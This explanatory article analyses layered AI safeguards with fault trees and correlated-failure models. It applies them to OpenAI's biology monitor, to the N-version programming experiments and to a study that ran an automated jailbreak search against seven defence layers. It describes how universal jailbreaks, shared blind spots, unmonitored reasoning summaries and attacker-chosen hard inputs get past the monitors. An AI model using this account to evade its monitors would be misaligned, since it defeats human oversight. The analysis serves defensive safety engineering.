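The top event is a harmful biology answer reaching the user on a single attempt, not somebody building a weapon, which according to OpenAI would take persistent use of the model over weeks or months. The tree leaves out account enforcement because a ban comes after the user has already received the answer that led to it. A ban matters over repeated attempts because it ends the series.

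Working backwards from the top event gives this tree:

- A harmful answer reaches the user, if either of these occurs (OR):
  - A shared blind spot defeats the model and the monitor together
  - Both of these occur (AND):
    - The model complies with the request
    - The monitor fails to block the answer, for any of these reasons (OR):
      - The topic classifier misses it
      - The reasoning monitor misses it
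      - It takes a route that the monitor doesn't cover

The AND gate represents the model and the monitor as redundant layers. A test by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is consistent with this. In 40 hours of attacks on ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers but not all.

FAR.AI also warned that the agent's safety relies so heavily on monitoring that the monitor could become a single point of failure. In the tree, the answer gets out only if the model complies and the monitor fails. If an attacker already has a jailbreak that makes the model comply nearly every time, the monitor is the only layer left, and any one of its three failures lets the answer out.

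OpenAI gives a possible example of the unmonitored route, even though the system covers all traffic. Users might briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, or in the record of its steps, before the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI thinks such summaries are unlikely to contain enough detail to do harm.

The shared blind spot is a common cause, like the cable room at Browns Ferry, and the published design plausibly contains one. OpenAI used a single taxonomy of biological threats to train the model, build the monitor and select accounts for review. If the taxonomy lists a dangerous technique as low-risk, the model will explain it, the monitor will let the explanation through and nobody will review the account. OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about where some of the taxonomy's lines belong, but says its policy errs on the side of caution.

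A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, can also be a common cause of failure if the same trick gets past both the model and the monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute attacked an earlier OpenAI model and an earlier version of the safeguards, and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before release but accepts that others may exist.

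With Astra, OpenAI has tried to make shared failures rarer. To "decorrelate" the safeguards, it keeps the model's training on biology requests separate from the training of the classifiers. This should help if the cause is a gap in shared training data, but not if it is a mistake in the policy that all the safeguards enforce.

### Putting numbers on it

The following five rates are illustrative. Some resemble OpenAI's published figures, but all five are assumed to describe the same set of harmful attempts, whereas the published figures describe different sets.

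- M, the model complies: 0.10
- T, the topic classifier misses: 0.04
- R, the reasoning monitor misses: 0.15
- U, the answer takes an unmonitored route: 0.01
- B, a shared blind spot defeats everything: 0.01

The minimal cut sets are {B}, {M, T}, {M, R} and {M, U}. If the basic failures are independent, these cut sets have probabilities of 0.010, 0.004, 0.015 and 0.001, which add up to 0.030.

For a tree this small, the exact result takes only two more steps. The monitor fails for at least one of its own three reasons with probability

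1 − 0.96 × 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.192

so the model and the monitor both fail for reasons of their own with probability 0.10 × 0.192 = 0.0192. Adding the blind spot through the OR gate gives

P(top) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.0192) = 0.0290

About 2.9% of harmful attempts succeed. The table compares this with what other methods produce from the same numbers.

| Method | Result | Compared with the exact figure |
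|---|---|---|
| Simple sum of all five failure modes | 0.31 | 11 times too high |
| Model and both tiers multiplied as three redundant layers | 0.0006 | 48 times too low |
| Model and monitor measured separately, then multiplied | 0.022 | A quarter too low |
| Sum over minimal cut sets | 0.030 | 3% too high |
| Exact | 0.029 | |

Simply adding the failure rates leaves out the AND gate, as it did in the electric power example. Multiplying the failure rates of all three layers is the opposite mistake, since it treats the two tiers of the cascade as redundant. It is easy to make because a diagram of the system shows three boxes in a row.

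The 0.022 has a subtler cause. An analyst who understands the cascade, but hasn't thought of the blind spot, tests the model and the monitor separately. The test attempts include some that fall into the blind spot, so these count as ordinary misses in both tests. The model appears to miss 10.9% and the monitor 20.0%, and the product is 0.0218. Both measurements are correct. The error comes from multiplying them, since the attempts in the blind spot are the same ones in both tests. (Leaving the blind spot out of the tree altogether, so that it affects no measured rate either, gives 0.0192.)

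Phi for the model and the monitor is only 0.06 here, so an analyst could easily miss the correlation in a test. In 1,000 harmful attempts run through both layers, the expected number of joint misses is 22 under the product estimate and 29 under the true rate, a difference that chance alone could produce. The analyst would need about 5,000 attempts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

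With the published miss rates for ChatGPT agent (12.1% for the model, 4.0% for the topic classifier and 16.2% for the reasoning monitor) and no blind spot or unmonitored route, the tree gives 0.024. With the model's other figure, 3.1%, it gives 0.006. Neither result is an estimate of how often the agent's safeguards failed, because the three rates come from different test sets and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the misses overlap.

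### Which repair helps most

A developer with limited time can decide which failure to work on by halving each failure rate in turn, keeping the others fixed, and recalculating the combined rate.

| Failure halved | From | To | Result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0195 | 33% |
| Reasoning monitor misses | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.0220 | 24% |
| Shared blind spot | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0241 | 17% |
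| Topic classifier misses | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0274 | 6% |
| Unmonitored route | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0286 | 1% |

The ranking differs from the order of the rates. The reasoning monitor has the highest miss rate, but the model ranks first because its failure is part of three of the four cut sets. The blind spot and the unmonitored route are equally likely, but fixing the blind spot helps twelve times as much because the blind spot can cause harm without any other failure.

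The cut sets give nearly the same ranking without recalculation. The three that contain the model's failure add up to 0.020, two-thirds of the 0.030 total, so halving the chance of that failure removes about a third of the total. Engineers call the two-thirds share the failure's Fussell-Vesely importance. The share is 50% for the reasoning monitor, 33% for the blind spot and 13% for the topic classifier. The shares add up to more than 100% because a cut set with two members counts towards both.

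Whatever the rates are, halving the model's failure rate always helps at least as much as halving any one of the monitor's, because a monitor failure matters only if the model also complies. Whether the model or the blind spot ranks first depends on the rates. In this tree, the blind spot ranks first if its probability exceeds 0.0192, the chance that the model and the monitor both fail for separate reasons.

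The order can also change after each improvement. Once the developer has halved the model's failure rate, the blind spot accounts for about half of the remaining combined failure rate. Halving the blind spot next would lower the combined rate to 0.0146, slightly better than the 0.0148 from halving the model's rate again.

Halving one tier's miss rate may have greater drawbacks than halving the other's. Lowering the reasoning monitor's threshold would catch more harmful answers, but it would also block more harmless ones. In OpenAI's test on hard cases, about a third of what the monitor flagged did not belong in the forbidden categories. Reducing the topic classifier's misses has smaller drawbacks, as in Anthropic's cascade, but it helps little. Suppose a second topic classifier, also with a miss rate of 0.04, fails independently of the first. The tier's miss rate falls from 0.04 to 0.0016,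 but the result for the whole tree falls only from 0.0290 to 0.0258.

### Do fault trees suit AI?

Some safety engineers think such trees are the wrong tool. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that fault trees and similar methods belong to hardware, whose components fail at random and at rates that engineers have recorded. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design flaw causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, and only changing the design removes the flaw. AI models are worse in this respect, because their designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf concludes that measuring failure rates as if failures were random is technically infeasible for software and draws attention away from the flaws that cause them.

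The difference changes what the numbers in the tree mean. A pump with a failure probability of 0.01 may start today and fail tomorrow, whereas a classifier that misses a particular prompt today will usually miss it again tomorrow. The classifier's miss rate therefore mostly reflects how many such prompts are in the test set, not chance events inside the classifier. The AND and OR gates still work, because their arithmetic applies to shares of a set of attempts as well as to random failures. But the result holds only for that set, and attackers choose their own prompts. If the illustrative tree used GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.7% failure rate for the model, the result would be 0.021. With the 89.7% from the jailbreak set, it would be 0.18, even if the monitor did no worse against jailbreaks.

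In Khlaaf's alternative, analysts first state where and how people will use the system, which makers of self-driving cars call its operational design domain. They then look for hazards within those limits and score each by its probability and severity. This addresses the problem of test sets directly, because analysts have to say which conditions a claim covers. But they still need the probability of each whole hazard, so a developer who has measured only the parts needs a way to calculate it from those measurements.

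Gutfraind and Bier (2025) go further in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* and propose managing risk without probabilities for now. Conventional risk analysis needs a complete list of possible accidents, each with a frequency and a consequence. They consider this impractical for systems built on large language models, particularly when an adversary adapts to the defences. Instead, they offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. Some make a system more robust by design, for example by passing its inputs and outputs through several different filters. Others help detect trouble early, confuse an attacker or plan in stages.

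The catalogue is long, but Gutfraind and Bier cite only one application of it, a project to stop a language model from making things up when it answers from a knowledge base. The people who reviewed the catalogue for that project judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31%. The study did not cover attackers. The approach also doesn't show a developer how much a second filter adds, which phi and the joint miss rate measure.

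The disagreement is limited, because Gutfraind and Bier recommend fault trees as a way to find weaknesses without calculating anything, and they expect probabilities to become useful as data accumulates. Even without any failure rates, OpenAI's tree shows that a shared blind spot is the only single failure that defeats all the safeguards, and that improving the model's refusals helps at least as much as improving any one part of the monitor by the same proportion.

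Other researchers want to keep numerical estimates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, build on the tradition that includes the Reactor Safety Study. In their method, assessors trace pathways from a property of an AI system, such as a capability or an area of knowledge, to a harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band, often as wide as a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. They also reconcile these judgements with benchmark and red-team results. A workbook then combines all the assessed risks into a report card.

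This framework therefore starts by combining judgements about whole pathways, not the measured miss rates of components. Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of Khlaaf's criticism. They write that fault trees "can prove insufficient" because an AI system can create new paths to failure that no diagram contains, and because nobody can take a neural network apart and measure its pieces as they could with a power grid. That objection is stronger for a tree of the model's inner workings than for a tree of its safeguards, because OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor are separate components that engineers deliberately connected, and OpenAI has measured each of them.

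Broad ranges reflect how little anyone knows about the failure rates, but they make the result less useful for decisions. Suppose the model's failure rate lies somewhere between 0.03 and 0.3 and the reasoning monitor's between 0.05 and 0.5. The probability that both fail could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.15, which is far too wide a range to show whether the model or the blind spot needs attention first. Wisakanto and colleagues base their case for the method on its record in nuclear power, aerospace and other industries. That record is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show how well the method works for AI failures.

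Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, published in July 2026, propose a formula for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps and act on the world. For each path that a failure can take through an agent, they calculate

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

The letters in the numerator stand for the frequency of the threat, how reachable the weak point is, how easily an attacker can exploit it, the severity of the final consequence, and how far the damage spreads on the way. K, the effectiveness of the controls, is the probability of a catastrophe within a set time under a baseline policy divided by the probability with the controls in place.

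Karim and colleagues find K with a Markov model, in which a system moves at fixed rates between states that include safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. Unlike a simple fault tree, this model can represent a race between an attack and the response to it. A control that detects every attack but reacts too late would hardly raise K, though it would score well in a fault tree that covers only detection.

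When several controls act on different steps of a path, Karim and colleagues say K can be approximated by multiplying their individual benefits. They warn that this double-counts when controls overlap, and that overlapping controls need a joint model. In the OpenAI tree, the model's refusals and the monitor, measured separately, reduce successful attempts by factors of 9.2 and 5.0. Multiplying these gives 46, but the true factor is 34 because the two controls share a blind spot.

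Karim and colleagues tested the framework by simulating two invented cases, a warehouse robot and an agent at a bank. For the robot, K was 1.53 and the chance of a catastrophe within three-quarters of a second was 51% with the controls on, which implies 77% without them. The risk score was about 2.56 million, with no unit. Karim and colleagues advise using the scores only for comparison, since nobody has calibrated them against real losses. The simulations used assumed parameter values, so they can show that the calculation works as intended, but not that the rates resemble those of any real robot or bank.

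## Knight and Leveson's 27 programs: why separately built layers miss the same cases

In the fault trees so far, layers fail together because of a shared event or weakness, such as the cable fire at Browns Ferry or a gap in OpenAI's taxonomy. Layers can also miss the same attempts without a shared cause, if some attempts are hard for every layer to catch. Software engineers learned this in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each.

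In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the majority answer is used. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. The expense of writing everything several times kept the technique mostly within safety-critical work. But according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again.

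### The experiment

The case for N-version programming depends on the versions failing independently, but nobody had properly tested that assumption. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All were graduate students or final-year undergraduates. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson rewrote its specification after an earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities.

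The students could choose their own algorithms and reference books but were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false results, and one wrong result counted as a failure.

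The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If programs with these rates failed independently, two or more would fail together on about 127 of the million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs. Their test statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts, was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The departure from independence was even greater for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when less than one would be expected under independence, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

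The overlap differed greatly from pair to pair. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, each failed on all of them. Version 22 was the least reliable, yet it and version 6 failed together on only 15 inputs, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

A second program still helped a lot. By the published counts, an average pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million, while an average single program failed on 702. If either program could do the job alone, as with redundant safeguard layers, adding the second would cut the failure rate 54-fold. Under the product estimate, the cut would be about 1,900-fold. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that groups of three programs using majority voting were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some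 groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Shared mistakes and different ones

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of the faults involved more than one program. In some cases, different students made the same mistake. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input where the second did.

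However, the same mistake doesn't always make programs fail together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

Many joint failures also came from faults that looked unrelated and sometimes sat in quite different parts of the programs. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they realised that the connection lay in what the programs had to compute for those inputs. Two people can get the same difficult case wrong for different reasons. So an engineer who compares two layers' known weaknesses and finds none in common has not shown that the layers miss different attempts.

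### The dispute

The result annoyed proponents of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They said the experiment had used a casual process, with "classroom programmers" and inadequate testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own work had given different results. In a UCLA study of six flight-control programs, only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before acceptance.

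Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study had counted faults and never tested whether failures were independent. As the cosine mistake shows, a count of faults reveals little about whether failures are independent. They had followed Avizienis's own published method, and their programs were more reliable than those of any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, whereas theirs let the programmers choose, which should have made the versions more diverse. As for the use of students, one participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that still shared failures with one by an inexperienced student at the other university.

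The reply is one side's account of the dispute, and it can't show that a better process would have made no difference. Its best evidence comes from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. The programmers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. That team also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson had rejected it only for the one application they tested. They said the result might not extend to others, and that N-version programming could still be useful if nobody assumed independence when calculating its reliability.

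### Varying difficulty

The students had worked separately, at two universities at least half a continent apart, yet their programs failed together. In a 1985 NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this can happen even if the programmers share nothing.

Eckhardt and Lee consider everyone who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on x. They call θ the intensity, and later authors call it the difficulty. For a safeguard, θ(x) is the chance that a layer built in a certain way misses attempt x.

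Now pick two programmers separately at random. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and since nothing connects the two choices, both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs that occur in use. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, so

joint rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

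The first term is the product estimate. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so it is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. When it is positive, separately built programs will on average fail together more often than the product estimate predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If each condition applies to both coins half the time, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin affects the other, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, which is higher than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

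The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose that 90% of harmful attempts are easy to recognise and each safeguard layer misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses half. The miss rate of each layer is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.059

and the joint miss rate of two layers is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.50² = 0.0251

The product estimate is 0.059², or 0.0035, so the true rate is seven times as high. Phi is 0.39.

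This happens because the first layer changes the mix of attempts that reach the second. Hard attempts are 10% of what the first layer receives but 85% of what it misses. The second layer therefore misses 43% of the attempts that reach it, compared with 5.9% in its own tests. Almost all the attempts that get past both layers are hard, so a third layer misses half of them and the joint miss rate falls only to 0.0125. If the layers were independent, the third would cut the rate seventeenfold. Getting below one miss in a thousand attempts would take three independent layers, or seven layers like these.

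Improving both layers on the hard attempts would lower the joint rate more than adding a third layer. If both layers missed a quarter of the hard attempts instead of half, the joint rate would fall fourfold, to 0.0063, while adding the third layer would only halve it. Perfecting both layers on the easy 90% would lower each layer's own miss rate but hardly change the joint rate.

Knight and Leveson's data fit this account. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about one in 800, and these inputs accounted for about a fifth of all the failures. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

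Eckhardt and Lee also applied their model to majority voting, using programs with an average failure rate of 0.0002 and assuming that no input would cause more than 10% of such programs to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough for a failure rate below one in a billion, but under the model it takes seventeen. If some inputs cause more than half of such programs to fail, adding versions can even make a vote less reliable, because the majority is usually wrong on those inputs. Redundant safeguards avoid this last problem because they don't vote.

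The model is more useful for explaining dependence than for predicting it. It gives an average over all the versions that people might have written, and a particular pair can do better or worse, as versions 6 and 22 did compared with versions 7 and 12. Littlewood and colleagues add that estimating θ for a single input requires trying many separately written versions on it, so a developer with two or three can't do it. The developer could instead measure the joint failure rate directly, but this becomes impossible when the rate is very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

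### Layers that find different things hard

The model assumes that both programs come from the same population, so that whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. Developers might make one team use a different programming language or a different way of testing, for example. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and the joint rate is

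joint rate = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for B, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, the same 10% of attempts were hard for both layers. We can vary only how much the two sets of hard attempts overlap, keeping each layer's share of hard attempts at 10% and its miss rate at 0.059.

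| Share of a layer's hard attempts that are also hard for the other | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.0251 |
| Half | 0.0131 |
| One tenth | 0.0035 |
| None | 0.0011 |

The product estimate is correct in the third row, where an attempt that is hard for one layer is no more likely than any other to be hard for the second. In the last row, the joint rate is less than a third of the product estimate. Testing either layer alone would give a failure rate of 0.059 in every row.

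Littlewood and Miller show that program versions can in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently, but a developer won't necessarily achieve this by hiring a second team with different tools. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely for program versions, but adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. It is therefore reasonable to try different methods if they don't make the individual layers worse, though doing so can have other drawbacks. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

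### When an opponent chooses the inputs

All of this assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but someone attacking a safeguard chooses them. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies because the next new kind of attack is uncertain to the defender, even if the attacker has already planned it. They accept that the situation changes once an attacker has found a hole, because he may then use it intensively until someone closes it.

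Littlewood and Strigini apply Littlewood and Miller's formula to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack. Several detectors on one network act as redundant layers. They expect higher miss rates than in the software experiments, because detectors miss attacks through the limits of their methods as well as through bugs. But a designer can see which signs each detector looks for, and so has a better chance of guessing which attacks it will miss. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend "tailored diversity", making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Their evidence that this can work is indirect and comes from an experiment on methods of finding software faults, in which combinations of different methods did better than they would have if the methods had missed faults independently.

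The two detectors with the lowest miss rates may therefore not make the best pair. The pair above that share their hard attempts have miss rates of 0.059 each and 0.0251 together. Replacing one of them with a detector that misses 10% of every kind of attack lowers the joint miss rate to 0.059 × 0.10 = 0.0059, less than a quarter of what it was, even though the new detector is worse by itself.

To find such pairs, Littlewood and Strigini advise measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. If at least one of the two detectors has the same miss rate for every attack within a type, the two fail independently within that type, and the joint rate is the sum over types of

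share of attacks × miss rate of A × miss rate of B

If this condition is doubtful, using the smaller of the two miss rates instead of their product gives an upper bound on how often both layers miss. For the two layers with no hard attempts in common, the bound is 0.01, well below the miss rate of 0.059 for either layer alone.

Separate rates also matter because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, attackers control the mix of attacks. Suppose an attacker learns which attempts are hard and sends only those. If the same attempts are hard for both layers, the joint miss rate rises from 0.025 to 0.25. If different attempts are hard for each layer, the attacker can do no better than to send only one layer's hard type, which raises the joint rate from 0.0011 to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both increases can be calculated from the rates by type, but not from the average of 0.059.

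Phi can also mislead here, because it depends on difficulty varying between attempts. When every attempt is equally hard, phi falls from 0.39 to zero. A tester who used only hard attempts would find that the two layers fail independently, even though together they miss one attempt in four.

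## Seven jailbreak defences attacked one by one and together

A fixed set of prompts can't measure a safeguard's miss rate against attackers who adapt their prompts to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed, computer scientists at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, therefore ran an automated attacker against each of seven layers separately and then against all seven stacked together. Comparing the two shows how well the separate results predict what gets through the full stack.

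### The layers, the requests and the grading

Five of the layers can block a prompt outright:

- The likelihood filter blocks text with stretches that the protected model finds very improbable, such as gibberish.
- The token-anomaly filter looks for odd text too, but uses simple surface statistics and no model.
- The guard model is a separate language model that classifies both prompts and answers against a safety policy.
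- The early probe and the middle probe read the protected model's internal activity, one near the start of the network and one halfway through.

The other two layers change what the model generates. The refusal prompt gives the model standing instructions that make it more likely to refuse. The perturbation aggregator makes four copies of each prompt, swaps 10% of the characters in each, and has the model answer all four. It then returns an answer from the majority, whether that majority refused or complied.

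Alotaibi and Ahmed put these layers around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because how layers fail together can't be studied if the layers rarely fail. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses far more readily.

The attack used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. For each request, a search program rewrote the prompt many times, keeping the versions that brought the model closer to complying. The program was given the identity of the layer it was attacking and could check its prompts against that layer. The researchers ran the search three times with different random choices, so each success rate comes from 300 attempts.

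Another language model graded each answer five times, and the majority verdict counted. It declined to judge 240 of the 8,003 answers. A second grader found 167 of these harmful, and leaving them out would have made most layers look 7 to 9 percentage points better than they were. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and found harm more often than the graders did. Using those labels raises each layer's miss rate by at most six points, which makes small differences between layers uncertain, but not large ones.

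### Attacked one at a time

The table gives the results for Vicuna with one layer at a time. The last column comes from 100 harmless requests on topics similar to the harmful ones.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.26 |
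| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Five of the seven layers gave no measurable protection. Two of them scored slightly worse than no protection, but only because the search against each layer started from prompts that had worked on the bare model and continued from there. How well the middle probe worked depended heavily on the attacker. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the prompts that the search produced.

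Each rate in the first column reflects both the layer and Vicuna's own refusals, because a prompt that passes the layer must still get a harmful answer out of the model.

### What "failing together" can mean

When an attacker adapts, it is no longer obvious what it means for two layers to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that researchers often confuse:

- The request overlap is the share of requests for which the attacker can get past each layer separately, using a different prompt for each.
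- The prompt overlap is the share of prompts that get past every layer when all the layers see the same prompt. This is the joint miss rate that the phi identity gives.
- The assembled rate is the share of requests for which the attacker gets a harmful answer out of the complete stack.

Request overlap and prompt overlap can differ widely. In an invented example, one layer blocks odd-looking text and another blocks openly dangerous requests. An attacker who faces only the first layer asks openly in normal prose, while one who faces only the second hides the request in odd-looking text. If both attacks succeed for the same 70 requests out of 100, the request overlap is 0.70. But each layer would have stopped every prompt that got past the other, so the prompt overlap is zero. An attacker who faces both layers needs a prompt that hides the request and still looks normal, and might find one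 for 40 of the requests. The assembled rate would then be 0.40.

A company that deploys a stack of defences needs to know the failure rate of the assembled stack. The most easily available results are for single defences, each tested with its own attack, and from these the company can work out the request overlap at best.

### Six layers without the guard model

With the guard model in place, so few attacks get through that every estimation method gives a failure rate near zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six layers without it.

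| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of the six rates | 4.34 |
| Product of the six rates | 0.14 |
| Request overlap | 0.473 |
| Best single layer | 0.647 |
| Attack on the assembled stack | 0.573 |

The sum exceeds 1, so it cannot be a probability. The product, 0.14, is about a quarter of the measured 0.573, mainly because it counts Vicuna's own refusals six times. Six layers that did nothing would each score 0.74, and their product would be 0.74^6, or 0.16, which is almost as low as the product for the real layers. To count the model's refusals only once, we can divide each layer's rate by 0.74, multiply the six ratios together, and multiply the result by 0.74. That gives 0.64, which is somewhat above the measured rate but much closer to it.

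The request overlap is also closer, but it is ten points too low. It was also too low, by 7 to 9 points, for all four pairs of layers that the researchers assembled and attacked. For the six layers on Llama 2, the request overlap was 0.013, while the assembled stack let through 0.063. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that an estimate built from separately tested layers is a best case. They attribute the gap to interaction, meaning that one layer changes what the next layer or the model receives.

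The perturbation aggregator can interact harmfully with a model's own refusals. It swaps characters in copies of a prompt to break the attack. But if the swaps disrupt the model's tendency to refuse instead, the model complies with most of the copies and the aggregator returns a harmful answer. This may have happened on Llama 2, which refused 70 of 100 attacked prompts by itself and only four behind the aggregator, though the two sets of prompts were different. On identical prompts, 53 attacks succeeded with the aggregator and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On Vicuna, the aggregator clearly helped on identical prompts.

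Interaction is probably not the whole explanation for the gap, because luck in the search also produces one. Two runs of the attack on bare Vicuna don't succeed on exactly the same requests. Each run succeeds on 74% of them, and phi between the runs is 0.62, so by the phi identity both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

Two layers that did nothing would thus have a request overlap of 0.67 and an assembled rate of 0.74, a gap of seven points without any interaction. The gaps for the real pairs were about the same, including a seven-point gap for the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly filter, which only block prompts and never alter them. We should expect a larger gap with six separate searches, because there are more chances for one of them to fail by bad luck.

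Whatever the cause, estimating a stack's miss rate from the request overlap leads to this error, though not always in the same direction. In earlier results from the same project, the six layers had a request overlap of 0.19, but the assembled stack let nothing through because the search never found a prompt that got past all six layers at once. That experiment ran the search only once, with the token-anomaly filter set to block more.

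The six layers together did somewhat better than the best single layer, 0.573 against 0.647. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

### False refusals

The figures for harmless requests, measured with all seven layers in place, give cleaner evidence of interaction between the layers because they did not depend on a search for prompts or on luck.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
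| Sum of the seven rates | 1.42 |
| Estimate if the layers refused independently | 0.81 |
| Requests that at least one layer refuses when tested alone | 0.60 |
| Requests that the assembled stack refuses | 0.83 |

The combined system wrongly refuses a request if any layer does, so overlap between the layers helps. Many layers refuse the same requests, partly because every layer's rate includes the 8% that Vicuna refuses on its own, and this overlap lowers the combined false refusal rate from 0.81 to 0.60.

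The full stack, however, refused 23 requests that no layer refuses by itself. The refusal prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator then gives it a garbled version of the request. The two changes together may cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. The independence estimate of 0.81 looks accurate only because it ignores two effects that nearly cancel out. The overlap lowers the rate by 21 points, and the interaction raises it by 23.

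On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, from a benchmark that tests for needless refusals, the assembled stack refused 398, too many for any real product. The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the first set of harmless requests. Adding the other six layers more than tripled that refusal rate but reduced the share of attacks that got through only to 2.3%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

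### How much of the overlap comes from the layers

Excluding the guard model, the request-level phi for the 15 possible pairs of layers ranges from 0.488 to 0.646. To check whether this reflects shared weaknesses, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated phi between separate runs of the attack on the bare model, which has no layers. The three comparisons averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Five of the 15 pairs exceed that average, but by 0.026 at most, so no pair's failures are clearly more correlated than those of two runs with no layers.

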